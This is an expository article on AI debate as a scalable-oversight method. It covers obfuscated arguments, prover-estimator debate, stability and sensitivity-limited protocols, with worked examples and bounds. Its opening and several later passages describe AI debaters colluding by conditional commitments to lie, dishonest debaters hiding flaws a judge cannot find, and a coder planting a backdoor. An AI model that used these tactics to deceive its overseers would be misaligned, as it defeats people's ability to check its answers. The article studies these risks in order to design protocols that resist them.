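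AI systems may be able to coordinate on lying without repeated debates. The UK AI Security Institute notes that they might show each other their code or reasoning, which would make their commitments more credible than people's. Each debater could commit to lying only if the other has made the same commitment, and to telling the truth otherwise. A debater who backed out would then face an honest opponent and get 0 instead of s, so any positive s would be enough to deter this. The institute's open problems include which equilibrium concept suits such agents and what it means for two models to be independent.

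Pairing debaters at random lowers the chance that the same two meet again. This helps little if all the debaters are copies of one model, because each copy can expect the next opponent to make the same choice it does.

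## Debaters with limited computing power

A reward for exposing lies does nothing if the critic can't find them. The PSPACE theorem avoids this problem by assuming the debaters have unlimited computing power. A trained model has a fixed size and limited time to compute a reply, so it may be unable to produce a winning reply even when one exists.

In the debate about the number of primes below 2ⁿ, Bob has to say which half of the range Alice miscounted, so he needs the right count for at least one half. The best method Irving and colleagues knew of takes about 2^(n/2) steps, which is a billion for n = 60 and about 10³⁰ for n = 200, where Bob can only guess. Li and colleagues note that, in general, finding the flawed subclaim may take far more computation than producing the subclaims did.

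If neither debater can count the primes, both can at least admit it. The worse case is a question whose answer both debaters know.

### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates they had run between people about physics problems. They found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate, even for an opponent who is sure the conclusion is wrong. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

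Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes that its makers did not publish. A computer can quickly show that the number is composite, meaning that it has factors other than 1 and itself, without finding any of them. Finding them is very hard, and the security of the RSA cryptosystem depends on that difficulty.

Suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. If it were composite, it would have a prime factor no larger than its square root, so she makes two subclaims, that there is no such factor below some number X and that there is none between X and the square root. Bob has run a primality test and knows that one of these is false, but if he could reliably tell which, he could factor the number. He picks one at random, and Alice splits that range in the same way. After 20 splits, the chance that the remaining range contains the factor is about one in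 a million, and it takes about 1,000 splits to get down to a single number.

Bob could instead present his own proof, which consists of a lemma and an argument that the lemma makes the test reliable. But Alice can reply, as he did to her, that one of the steps must be wrong, though she can't tell which. Every step the judge checks in Bob's proof will be right, but so will almost every step the judge checks in Alice's, so it would take an enormous number of spot checks to tell the two proofs apart.

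Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to fool anyone, because the two arguments look so different. Bob could explain that factoring is much harder than checking a short proof, so failing to find a mistake is evidence for the short proof but not for the argument that relies on factoring. They could find no such difference in the physics debates. They could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they studied, and the honest arguments were also long and easy to overturn. Two of the honest arguments had about 30 claims each when less than half written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim to side with the honest debater.

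In general, to defend a false conclusion F, Alice picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and claims both A and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these claims is false, and she doesn't know which. She can then defend each claim in the same way with a further statement. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, of which one is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

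A commenter proposed that the honest debater start a debate about whether the opponent's argument is of this kind. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but an expert's suspicion may rest on having solved many similar problems, which a layperson can't check in a debate. More generally, Barnes and Christiano say that experts can be justifiably 90% confident in many more answers than they could support with an argument a layperson could follow at every step.

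Limiting the debaters' computing power shrinks the class of problems that debate can settle from PSPACE to MA, the problems whose "yes" answers have a proof of manageable length that a randomised checker can verify. Later protocols have pursued the two kinds of argument that remain, those small enough to search for a flaw and those so robust that only many flaws together could make them wrong.

### Writing the whole argument out

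*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) takes the first route. Its protocols are "doubly efficient" because the honest debater and the judge both have manageable workloads. If solving a problem takes T steps, the honest debater needs time roughly proportional to T log T to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with T.

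In the simplest version, the cross-examination described earlier, Alice writes out every step of the computation. When she is wrong, Bob can always find a faulty step by repeating the computation and looking for the first difference. Obfuscation fails because Alice has to write down the steps she would like to leave implicit. To defend the claim that RSA-2048 is prime, she would have to record a check of every possible factor up to a number with more than 300 digits.

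A second version covers judgements that people disagree about. Suppose a researcher asks for a review of the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn, and Alice excludes a study as flawed. She must state the probability that a person would agree, say 3/4. If Bob challenges her, human raters judge whether the study is flawed, and she wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to 3/4. The honest side wins at least 60% of the time if small errors in such probabilities have only a limited effect on the final result.

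The number of raters is constant but large. In the written proof, a challenge requires about 20 million samples of human judgement even when the result is no more sensitive than the individual judgements. That is too many for practical use, so the protocol's value is in showing that the human effort need not increase with the length of the argument. The researchers also checked a version of the theorem, with different constants, in the proof language Lean.

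The more basic limitation is that Alice has to write out the whole argument. If the argument splits every claim into ten and does this 12 times, she must produce a trillion claims at the bottom level alone. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether a protocol could keep the honest debater's work manageable when the argument is too long to write down.

### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

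Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) try the second route in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, which no longer requires Bob to find the false subclaim. Alice, the prover, answers the question and splits her answer into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each subclaim is true. Alice then bets that one of his probabilities is too high or too low.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks a subclaim and bets that 90% is too low. If the subclaim is true she gains 0.1, and if it is false she loses 0.9, so her expected gain is

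0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Betting that 90% is too high also has an expected gain of 0. The obfuscation hides the flaw from both Alice and Bob, so she can't expect to gain by betting against an honest estimate that reflects their shared uncertainty.

If Alice knew where the flaw was, she could pick the false subclaim, bet that 90% was too high, and gain 0.9. When a commenter asked about this case, Irving replied that the protocol assumes the two debaters are the same model or similar ones. He also suggested letting Bob see Alice's reasoning or the context she works from. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, he expects that she can make arguments Bob can't defend against. A coder that has planted a backdoor is dangerous for this reason, unless Bob can draw on what the coder knows.

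### Stability

Bob can also use probabilities to cheat. Suppose Alice makes a true claim that depends on 100 subclaims, all of them true. Bob says that exactly one is false and gives each a 99% chance of being true. He has denied the whole claim while misstating each subclaim's probability by only one percentage point, so even if Alice knows they are all true, she gains only 0.01 by betting against him.

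Honest arguments therefore have to prevent small errors from adding up to a large one, and stability measures how well they do this. Bob may choose any joint probabilities for the answers to the subclaims, as long as each subclaim on its own has at most a probability ε of being wrong. The argument has stability ρ if, whatever he chooses, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. A smaller ρ means a more robust argument.

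With three true subclaims, ρ depends on how they combine:

- If the conclusion needs all three, Bob can make exactly one of them wrong at a time, each with probability ε. The conclusion is then wrong with probability 3ε, so ρ is 3.
- If the conclusion follows the majority, Bob has to make two wrong at once. He can do this to each of the three possible pairs with probability ε/2. Each subclaim belongs to two pairs and is wrong with probability ε, while the conclusion is wrong with probability 1.5ε. So ρ is 1.5.

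Li and colleagues give an example from social science. Alice argues that a modelling assumption is justified because most published papers on the subject are correct and support it. She claims that two thirds of them do. A quarter of those supporting papers, or a sixth of all the papers, would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. The conclusion can therefore be wrong at most four times as often as the individual papers, and ρ is 4. If only 50 papers out of 99 supported the assumption, one mistake would overturn the majority and ρ would be 50. For a conclusion that needs all its subclaims to be true, ρ is the number of subclaims.

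### The protocol step by step

Let d be the number of times the debate splits a claim, and q the number of subclaims each time.

1. Alice answers the main question "yes" or "no", and Bob gives a probability p that the answer is "yes". The protocol draws "yes" with probability p and pays Alice 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ if the draw matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether p is too low, too high or about right, and splits the current claim into q subclaims whose answers would settle it.
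3. Bob goes through the subclaims in order and gives each a probability, which can depend on how the earlier ones turn out.
4. The protocol draws answers to the subclaims from Bob's probabilities and works out what they imply for the current claim, scoring 1 for true and 0 for false. If Alice said that p was too low, she receives this score minus p. If she said it was too high, she receives p minus the score. If she said it was about right, she receives nothing.
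5. Alice picks one subclaim to continue with, and Bob's overall probability for that subclaim becomes the new p.
6. After d rounds of steps 2 to 5, Alice again says whether p is too low or too high. The judge decides whether the last subclaim is true, and the judge's answer replaces the random draw in the same formula.

The protocol multiplies the rewards in the first round by 1/ρᵈ and increases this multiplier by a factor of ρ in each later round, so it reaches 1 when the judge decides. Bob receives the negative of Alice's total. If the judge needs evidence for the last subclaim, a copy of Alice with no record of the debate must supply it, which stops her from tailoring the evidence to the dispute.

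### When Alice is honest

The rewards grow because Bob can shrink a lie by a factor of ρ each time he passes it down a level. For example, if a claim is split once into three true subclaims that combine by majority, then ρ is 1.5 and d is 1. If both debaters are honest, Alice receives only the initial reward of 1/1.5² ≈ 0.44.

Now suppose Bob says that the main claim has only a 20% chance of being true. This cuts Alice's expected initial reward to 0.09. Alice says that 20% is too low, and Bob has to decide how far to keep up the lie.

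| Bob's probability for each subclaim | Alice's reward when Bob's estimates conflict | Alice's reward when the judge decides | Total from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (he gives up the lie) | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 75% | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| 47% (just enough to imply 20%) | 0 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Bob loses the same amount wherever he returns to the truth, and Alice gets 0.62 instead of 0.44. In a deeper debate, the same cancellation happens at every level. The protocol therefore satisfies completeness, meaning that if Alice can answer all the subclaims and her argument has stability ρ, she can guarantee herself an expected payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ by being honest, whatever Bob's strategy and computing power.

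### When Alice lies

For soundness, Bob needs probabilities that Alice can't profitably bet against, even if someone else could give better ones. It is enough if Alice can't run any test that shows, on average over the questions, whether a set of answers came from Bob's probabilities or from the truth. Computer scientists call this indistinguishability. In the example with ten subclaims, Bob's 90% has this property if Alice has no clue about where the flaw is.

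Alice's bets are themselves tests of this kind. If she could make money by saying "too low" about certain subclaims, her own strategy would distinguish Bob's answers from the true ones. So when his probabilities are indistinguishable to her, she earns almost nothing from betting, and only the initial reward is left. She collects that about as often as her answer is right. For any strategy Alice adopts, there is a Bob who holds her average payoff below

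(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η is a margin that Bob can make as small as he likes by computing more.

The proof constructs Bob by repeated correction. He starts by treating every combination of answers as equally likely. If Alice can detect a difference from the truth using her strategy, he adjusts his probabilities to remove it, and then looks for another. The number of corrections is at most proportional to 1/η² when the other quantities are fixed. Each correction uses the true answers, so nobody could carry out this procedure on a question that needs a debate. The proof therefore shows that a good Bob of limited size exists, but he would still have to be found through training.

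Bob's size is at most proportional to q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η², where n is the length of the question. Each step of his computation may consult Alice's strategy. The exponential factor arises because Bob keeps track of all 2^q combinations of answers. With three subclaims, q × 2^(3q) is about 1,500, and with ten it is about 10 billion, so each split must produce only a few subclaims.

Soundness doesn't depend on stability or on Alice being able to answer her subclaims. If either condition fails, Alice may get a lower reward for honesty, but she still can't get a high reward by lying. This is what Brown-Cohen and Irving mean when they say the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe.

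### Why the estimator replies second

When Alice commits to a strategy first, Bob can consult it and correct the specific errors it exploits, so his probabilities only have to withstand that particular Alice. If Bob had to commit first, Alice could search for questions on which he is overconfident and bet on those. Any Bob of limited size would probably have such weaknesses against some possible opponent.

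The theorem therefore concerns Stackelberg equilibria in which Alice leads, and Bob must be allowed more computing power than she is. In training, this means updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she learns from debates against something close to his best reply.

The result covers every approximate equilibrium of this kind. For a chosen ε, it requires the following:

- Alice has an honest strategy within her computing limits that can answer the main question and every subclaim it leads to.
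- That strategy's arguments have stability ρ. This condition and the previous one may fail on some questions, as long as the failures take no more than 2ε/ρᵈ⁺¹ off her average honest payoff.
- Each split produces a small, fixed number of subclaims.
- The judge answers the final subclaims correctly.
- Bob has enough computing power to achieve η = ε/ρᵈ⁺¹.
- Training stops only when Alice is within α of the best payoff she could secure as leader and Bob is within α of his best reply, with α below ε/ρᵈ⁺¹.

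Alice's answer is then correct with probability above 1 − 5ε on questions from the distribution used in training. The argument is the one behind the earlier test for approximate equilibria. If she is wrong on a fraction e of questions, soundness limits her payoff to (1 − e)/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η + α. An honest strategy would give her at least (1 − 2ε)/ρᵈ⁺¹, and she can't be more than α below that. It follows that

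e ≤ 2ε + ρᵈ⁺¹(η + 2α) < 5ε.

This guarantee is an average over questions, so the wrong answers could all fall on one unusual kind of question. It also applies to the answer Alice gives at the start, and the payoff from a single debate is only a noisy sign of whether that answer was right. Li and colleagues consider the average-case guarantee and the reliance on Stackelberg equilibrium to be the protocol's main weaknesses. Their successor protocol removes both.

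### What it would cost

Suppose each claim splits into three true subclaims, the debate goes four levels deep, and ε is 0.05.

| | Majority of the three | All three needed |
|---|---|---|
| Stability ρ | 1.5 | 3 |
| Alice's honest payoff, 1/ρ⁵ | about 0.13 | about 0.004 |
| Required η, and upper limit on α | about 0.007 | about 0.0002 |
| 1/η² | about 23,000 | about 24 million |

Doubling ρ makes the honest payoff 32 times smaller and multiplies the bound on Bob's computation by 1,024. In the second case, training also has to come within 0.0002 of equilibrium, even though the judge's round alone can move a payoff by as much as 1.

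The theorem guarantees only that Alice is right more than 75% of the time. Raising this to 95% requires an ε of 0.01, which multiplies 1/η² by 25, to about 580,000 for the majority and 590 million when all three subclaims are needed.

Alice's average payoff can give a better assurance than the theorem's general bound. If she averages 0.125 in the majority case against a Bob who achieves η, soundness implies that she answers at least about 90% of questions correctly.

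A tree with three branches and four levels has only 81 claims at the bottom, so in this example it would be much easier to check them all. The protocol can only save work on deeper trees. Each extra level multiplies the number of claims at the bottom by q and multiplies 1/η² by ρ². For the majority vote, these factors are 3 and 2.25, so the protocol eventually takes less work than checking every claim. When all three subclaims are needed, they are 3 and 9, so the bound gets worse with depth compared with checking everything. A trained Bob may need less than the bound suggests, but the bound gives no reason to expect savings on arguments in which every step matters.

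### What the July 2026 revision corrected

The main theorem in the first preprint, from June 2025, had an error caused by the preprint's definition of stability. The definition considered only cases in which each of Bob's probabilities was within ε of the truth regardless of how the earlier subclaims had turned out. An argument was stable if its conclusion then moved by less than ε, so errors had to shrink from one level to the next.

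For a majority of three true subclaims with ε = 0.05, that definition allows Bob to make each subclaim wrong 5% of the time, more or less independently. Two of them are then wrong together only about 0.7% of the time, so the argument looks extremely stable. But the protocol also lets Bob link his errors. He can say that the first subclaim has a 5% chance of being false and that, if it is, one of the others is certainly false too. If he spreads his doubt evenly over the three pairs, the conclusion is wrong 7.5% of the time, about ten times as often. His probabilities are badly off only after one of the subclaims has come out false, which happens in 7.5% of draws, so an honest Alice can seldom bet against them.

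The revised text limits only each subclaim's overall probability of being wrong and lets Bob link the errors in any way. Under this definition, ρ is at least 1 whenever the subclaims can affect the conclusion, because Bob can always make a decisive group of them wrong together. Errors may therefore grow from level to level, and the honest payoff of 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ shrinks as they do. The guarantee changed from 1 − 4ε to 1 − 5ε. The rewards also became less steep. In the 2025 version they had to increase by a factor of at least 1/ε in each round, which is 20 for ε = 0.05, while the factor for the majority vote is now 1.5.

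### Does this solve the problem of obfuscated arguments?

Commenting on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Beth Barnes praised the formal work but said it shouldn't much change people's views on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break claims into parts. A judge could always avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty she and Christiano described was how to avoid being fooled without also rejecting honest arguments that look the same, and she doesn't think the protocol solves their original examples.

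The stability condition supports Barnes's point. A proof with 1,000 necessary steps is the kind of honest argument that an obfuscated one resembles, and with ρ at 1,000 the protocol gives the proof's author almost no reward for telling the truth. Barnes was commenting on the 2025 definition, which excluded such proofs. The revised definition allows them, but with requirements that nobody could meet.

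Jacob Pfau of the UK AI Security Institute asked whether Barnes was underrating the result, since many people had thought that obfuscation might also let dishonest debaters win. For them, a proof that debaters gain nothing by lying, even when the opponent can't find the lie, would be significant. Barnes replied that she had always regarded the problem as one of completeness. They seem to disagree more about what people believed before the theorem than about the theorem itself.

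In 2025, Brown-Cohen and Irving proved that a stable version of an argument exists whenever each claim that people have to judge has enough independent evidence behind it. The construction takes a majority vote over the evidence, much as John von Neumann used majority votes in the 1950s to build reliable machines from unreliable parts. They don't settle whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. Stability is arguably desirable anyway, because when people's judgements are fuzzy, a conclusion that changes with any one of them isn't very trustworthy. Scientists who combine many studies routinely check whether dropping a single study would alter the result.

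That proof used the earlier definition of stability, under which a vote made errors shrink. Under the revised definition, a unanimous vote among three pieces of evidence has a ρ of 1.5, and ρ rises towards 2 with more pieces, because Bob can always cast doubt on a bare majority of them at once. Votes still do much better than chains of necessary steps, but errors now grow with every level.

Someone also has to establish that the evidence is independent. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a person shown three pieces of evidence could tell whether they are independent, and leave open how often independent evidence can be found in practice. Pfau suggested testing this with questions such as whether a particular textbook uses one theorem to prove another, when the debaters can see the proof but the judge can't. The debaters would have to argue from what makes a proof natural, and he finds it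 unclear what would count as independent evidence in such a debate.

Barnes sees two possible ways forward. Obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice, perhaps because people and models seldom know something without also having a short and stable argument for it. She thinks counterexamples are easy to find, such as translating a language without any parallel texts, but allows that they may be uncommon. She also says that the honest debaters in her own experiments might have done better by relying more on independent lines of evidence.

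The other possibility is a protocol that can detect whether debaters would be able to find a flaw if there were one. A mathematician who understands primality tests can quickly tell whether a proposed lemma about them is right, but not which range of numbers contains a hidden factor. If a protocol could detect that difference, the judge could trust some of the long arguments that requiring stability makes impractical, those in which every step matters.

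## Limiting how much a conclusion depends on any one claim

Li and colleagues replace the bets in prover-estimator debate with a limit on how sensitive Alice's arguments may be to errors. Their protocol covers the same class of questions, those with stable arguments, but it has a known minimum chance of exposing a wrong answer on every question.

### The rules

The designer fixes the number of levels d, the number of subclaims q in each split, a sensitivity limit ρ, and a simple rule for combining the answers to subclaims, such as a majority vote. Alice answers the main question. At each level:

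1. Alice splits the current claim into q subclaims and answers each one. By the combining rule, these answers must lead to the answer she has already given for the current claim, or she loses.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If the sensitivity is above ρ, he demonstrates this and Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks one subclaim at random, using probabilities that come from the same calculation, and the debate moves to that subclaim.

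After d levels, the judge answers the one claim that is left. Alice wins if the judge agrees with her.

In a code review, the coder might claim that a function works because at least two of three independent tests are sound and give the right result. The coder answers "true" for all three. The reviewer picks the second test, and the coder has to defend it with three further subclaims.

### Measuring sensitivity

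A group of subclaims is a sensitive block if reversing Alice's answers to all of them would reverse the conclusion. Fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight the sensitive blocks can have if each block B has a weight w(B) of at least 0 and the blocks containing any one subclaim have a combined weight of at most 1.

This is a linear program, so it has a partner problem, called its dual, with the same optimal value. The dual gives each subclaim i, instead of each block, a weight tᵢ of at least 0. It minimizes the total weight while requiring the weights in every sensitive block to add up to at least 1. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes the original problem as packing the blocks and the dual as hitting them. Bob uses the dual's solution, picking subclaim i with probability tᵢ divided by the total weight.

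For a majority of three subclaims, all of which Alice calls true, any two form a sensitive block. Each subclaim belongs to two of the three pairs, so each pair can have a weight of 1/2, for a total of 1.5. In the dual, a weight of 1/2 on each subclaim gives every pair a weight of 1, and the total is again 1.5. No solution of the dual can total less than a solution of the packing problem, so both of these solutions are optimal.

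If the conclusion needs all three subclaims (a logical AND), each one is a sensitive block by itself. Each block can have a weight of 1 and each subclaim must have a weight of 1, so both totals are 3. Sensitivity also depends on Alice's answers.

| Combining rule | Alice's answers | Bob's weights | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | True, true, true | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1.5 |
| Majority | True, true, false | 1, 1, 0 | 2 |
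| All needed | True, true, true | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |
| All needed | True, true, false | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |

In the last row, Alice denies the conclusion because one necessary subclaim is false, so Bob only has to look at that one.

Unequal weights help when some evidence counts for more. Suppose one report has two votes, three others have one each, and the conclusion needs three of the five votes. If Alice calls all four reports sound, her conclusion is false only if the two-vote report and at least one other are unsound, or if all three one-vote reports are. The best weights are 2/3 for the two-vote report and 1/3 for each of the others, for a total of 5/3. Bob therefore picks the two-vote report 40% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time, so whenever the conclusion is false, he picks an unsound report with probability at least 60%. If he chose evenly among the four, that probability could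 be as low as 50%.

The values 1.5 and 3 are also the stabilities of these arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that stability and fractional block sensitivity are the same quantity. The conversion sets w(B) to the probability that exactly the subclaims in B are wrong, divided by the error ε allowed for each subclaim. Stability is used with the correct answers, whereas Bob measures sensitivity at the answers Alice gives.

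Bob can prove that an argument is too sensitive by listing blocks and weights that total more than ρ, and anyone can check the list by arithmetic. Without such a check, Bob could win every debate by just asserting that the argument was too sensitive. Calculating the sensitivity is easy for a few subclaims or for a regular rule like a majority vote, but the number of possible blocks doubles with each extra subclaim.

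### Why Bob catches a wrong answer

Suppose Alice's answer to the current claim is wrong, and her split passes both checks. Let B be the set of subclaims she answered wrongly.

1. B can't be empty. If all her answers were right, the combining rule would give the right answer to the current claim, but it gives her wrong one.
2. Correcting the answers in B reverses the conclusion, so B is a sensitive block. Its weights in the dual therefore add up to at least 1.
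3. All the weights together total at most ρ, because Alice passed the sensitivity check. Bob therefore picks a subclaim in B with probability at least 1/ρ.

When he does, Alice starts the next level with another wrong answer, and the same argument applies. The bound of 1/ρ holds at each level whatever happened earlier, so the chance that she is still defending a wrong answer after d levels is at least ρ⁻ᵈ. The judge then rules against her. She also loses if she fails a check along the way, so her total probability of losing is at least ρ⁻ᵈ.

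A single run may catch few lies, so the designer repeats the debate and rejects Alice's answer if she loses any run. A wrong answer survives N runs with probability at most (1 − ρ⁻ᵈ)ᴺ. Alice may change her arguments between runs, but she has to keep the same main answer. For three-way splits and four levels, with ρ set as low as each rule permits when all the answers are "true":

| | Majority (ρ = 1.5) | All three needed (ρ = 3) |
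|---|---|---|
| Minimum chance of catching a wrong answer in one run | 16/81, or about 0.20 | 1/81, or about 0.012 |
| Runs for a 99% chance | 21 | 371 |
| Final claims in the whole tree | 81 | 81 |

When all three subclaims are needed, the judge would do less work by checking the whole tree. The majority rule saves work, and the saving grows with depth. At ten levels, 264 runs are enough for a tree with 59,049 final claims.

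A higher ρ allows more arguments but requires more runs. In the four-level majority tree, a limit of 1.5 excludes an Alice who admits that one of three subclaims is false. Raising the limit to 2 allows her argument, but increases the number of runs that guarantees 99% detection from 21 to 72.

These figures assume that the judge is never wrong about a final claim. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that formal analyses of this kind treat human judgments as correct by definition. If the judge instead erred at random on 1% of final claims, an honest Alice would have a 19% chance of losing at least one of 21 runs, and a 98% chance of losing at least one of 371.

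The designer could tolerate a few losses and judge Alice by how often she loses over repeated runs. In the majority case, an honest Alice would lose about 1% of runs and a dishonest one at least 20%, so a few dozen runs would be enough to tell them apart. When all three subclaims are needed, the rates could be as close as 1% and 2.2%, and telling them apart reliably would take more than 2,000 runs. More runs wouldn't help against systematic errors.

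### Is honesty a dominant strategy?

Li and colleagues describe honest and correct play as a dominant strategy for both debaters. Their completeness theorem supports this for Alice on questions where she can find a suitable split at every level, answer all the subclaims correctly and stay within the sensitivity limit. By doing so, she wins every run whatever Bob does, so no other strategy can do better.

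The soundness theorem shows only that if Alice's main answer is wrong, a Bob who follows the rules catches her with probability at least ρ⁻ᵈ. His prescribed strategy is not dominant in a single run. For example, if Alice calls three subclaims true and the first two are false, Bob's random choice exposes her two times in three, while always picking the first subclaim would expose her every time. With enough runs for 99% detection, his prescribed strategy is nearly dominant when the main answer is wrong, because no other strategy could improve his chance of winning by more than one percentage point.

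Neither theorem covers a true answer whose honest argument is too sensitive. Suppose a debate has one level, Bob follows the rules, and the sensitivity limit is 1.5. The conclusion needs a majority of its three subclaims to be true, and exactly two are.

| Alice's main answer | Her answers to the subclaims | Sensitivity | Chance of winning one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| True (correct) | True, true, false (all correct) | 2 | 0 |
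| True (correct) | True, true, true (one wrong) | 1.5 | 2/3 |
| False (wrong) | False, false, false (two wrong) | 1.5 | 1/3 |

An honest Alice always loses here, and she does best by exaggerating the evidence for a true conclusion. Over 21 runs, the exaggeration would almost certainly fail too, so the protocol would reject a true answer. A loss for Alice means only that she hasn't established her answer, so an overseer who took it as evidence for the opposite answer could be badly misled.

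On questions where honesty guarantees a win, the protocol passes the general test for ruling out untruthful equilibria. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, honesty guarantees Alice a payoff of 1. When her main answer is wrong, Bob's prescribed strategy keeps her expected payoff at or below 1 − ρ⁻ᵈ. So in every Nash equilibrium, Alice gives the correct main answer to every such question that the debaters face with positive probability.

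If Bob is free to pick any subclaim, Alice's answers to the subclaims must be correct as well. Otherwise he could steer the debate to a wrong one, follow the rules from there, and sometimes win. Her subclaim answers no longer have to be correct if the designer forces Bob to use the prescribed probabilities. In the second row of the sensitivity table, the third subclaim has a weight of 0, so Alice could call it false when it is true without any risk. A reader who relied on the subclaims might then be misled, even though the main verdict would still be right.

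This equilibrium argument works even with a single run, but repetition matters because training stops short of an exact equilibrium. Suppose neither debater can gain more than 0.02 by changing strategy, and honesty guarantees a win on every question. In the four-level majority debate, Alice could then be wrong on up to 20% of questions with one run, but at most 4% with 21 runs. When all three subclaims are needed, one run gives no useful limit, and reaching the 4% limit takes 371 runs.

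After training, the developer can also repeat the debate on a question that matters, and the 99% detection rate then applies to that particular question.

### What each debater has to know

Bob doesn't need to know which subclaim is false. He needs only the combining rule, Alice's answers and a source of random numbers, so an ordinary program could take his place. Obfuscation gives Alice no extra protection against him, because his chance of picking a false subclaim is the same whether or not anyone knows where it is. The same random procedure works against every Alice, so its success doesn't depend on training Bob to respond to her.

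Alice bears most of the burden because she can't predict which subclaim Bob will pick, so she must be able to answer every one in her tree. In any one run she answers only q of them per level, which is 12 out of 120 in the four-level example. If she knows that a conclusion is true but can't answer the parts of any suitable argument for it, she gets no guarantee.

Long proofs remain a problem even if Alice understands every step. Suppose a proof has 1,024 necessary steps, and she keeps splitting it in half, which takes ten levels. Each split has a sensitivity of 2 because it depends on both halves. If the proof is false, it could have only one bad step, and the protocol would need about 4,700 runs to have a 99% chance of finding it. The judge would do better to check every step once. The protocol strengthens the guarantee for stable arguments, but it doesn't answer Barnes's objection that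 honest arguments may look just like obfuscated ones.

### The fewest questions a checker can ask

Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better on a given argument if the only way to learn a human judgment is to ask for it. They combine an honest Bob and the judge into a single checker that can see the whole tree and talk to Alice without limit. They then count the number of questions, m, that the checker asks about final claims.

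Suppose every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ. For any such checker, there is another possible set of human judgments that reverses the main conclusion but changes the checker's probability of accepting it by at most m/ρᵈ. A checker whose error rate is at most ε in both cases must therefore ask at least

(1 − 2ε)ρᵈ

questions. With four levels and an error rate of 1%, this means at least 5 questions for the majority rule and 80 when all three subclaims are needed. The protocol's 21 and 371 runs, each with one final question, are within a factor of five of these minimums.

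The four-level majority tree shows how the proof works. If all 81 final claims are true, reversing the main conclusion takes only 2⁴ = 16 false ones, because a claim becomes false when two of its three subclaims are false. There are many ways to choose these 16, and if the pairs are chosen at random, each final claim is among them with probability 16/81.

A checker that asks m questions will therefore ask at most 16m/81 questions about the chosen claims, on average over these choices. So there is at least one choice of 16 claims that it asks about no more often than this. Suppose those 16 claims are false and Alice behaves as she did before. Until the checker asks about one of them, it sees exactly what it would have seen if they were true, so it will usually reach the same verdict.

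When all the subclaims are needed, one false claim out of 81 is enough to change the conclusion, and the checker has to ask about nearly all of them. For other rules, the packing weights determine how to choose the false claims, and the sensitivities of the levels multiply. Li and colleagues note that this multiplication follows a known pattern from research on how many bits an algorithm must read. *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures* (Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan, 2013) also interprets the dual weights as probabilities for spot-checking an untrusted input.

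### What the bound rules out

The bound holds however the checker questions Alice, so cleverer cross-examination cannot get around it. Adding more evidence beneath a sensitive argument does not help either. If each of three necessary claims rests on a majority of three others, the sensitivity of the whole argument rises from 3 to 3 × 1.5 = 4.5. Alice would have to find a different argument with lower overall sensitivity.

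However, the bound counts questions from Bob and the judge together, so the judge's share can be very small. Li and colleagues observe that the earlier protocol in which Alice writes everything out needs only one question to the judge, but its running time grows with the whole tree, as qᵈ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that a judge needs to read only about log n bits, but their result assumes that Bob already knows where the error is.

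A trained Bob might also know a lot about human judgment without asking. If he can answer the same subclaims as Alice, he can compare her answers with his own and go straight to a subclaim on which they differ. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could use this ability to get past the bound. The ability would help little against an Alice who deliberately chose subclaims that neither of them could answer.

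The proof also assumes that the final claims are all different, and that the answers to some could change while the rest stayed the same. If the final claims were all the same, one answer would settle them all. Strongly related human judgments might likewise need fewer questions, but a designer would have to know how they are related.

### Opening the black box

A proof method relativises if it still works when everyone can consult a black box. The UK AI Security Institute argues that results about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety, because overseers can question people but can't read a program that produces their answers. The institute treats this as a rule of thumb and says an exception could be good news, since methods that don't relativise are often stronger.

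The best-known example of such a method lets a weak checker verify answers to any problem in PSPACE with one untrusted AI system and no opponent. It turns logical statements into polynomials. "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y), which give the usual results when 0 means false and 1 means true. The AI system makes claims about these polynomials, and the checker tests them at random points. Two different polynomials in one variable, each of degree at most 100, agree at no more than 100 points, so a test at a point chosen at random from a million misses a false claim with probability at most 1 in 10,000.

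The method avoids searching a long proof for one false step, because a single error changes the polynomial almost everywhere. But the checker has to evaluate the statement at values other than 0 and 1. This can't be done if part of the statement is a human judgment, because there is no answer a person would give when x is, for example, 7.

*How to Avoid Debate* studies two cases in which one prover is enough even with a black box. In the first, the result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the black box's answers change, and some of the protocols need only about 1/ε questions. This is consistent with the lower bound. In the four-level majority tree, changing any 15 of the 81 final answers never reverses the conclusion, so 1/ε is 81/15, or 5.4, which is close to the ρᵈ of 5.1.

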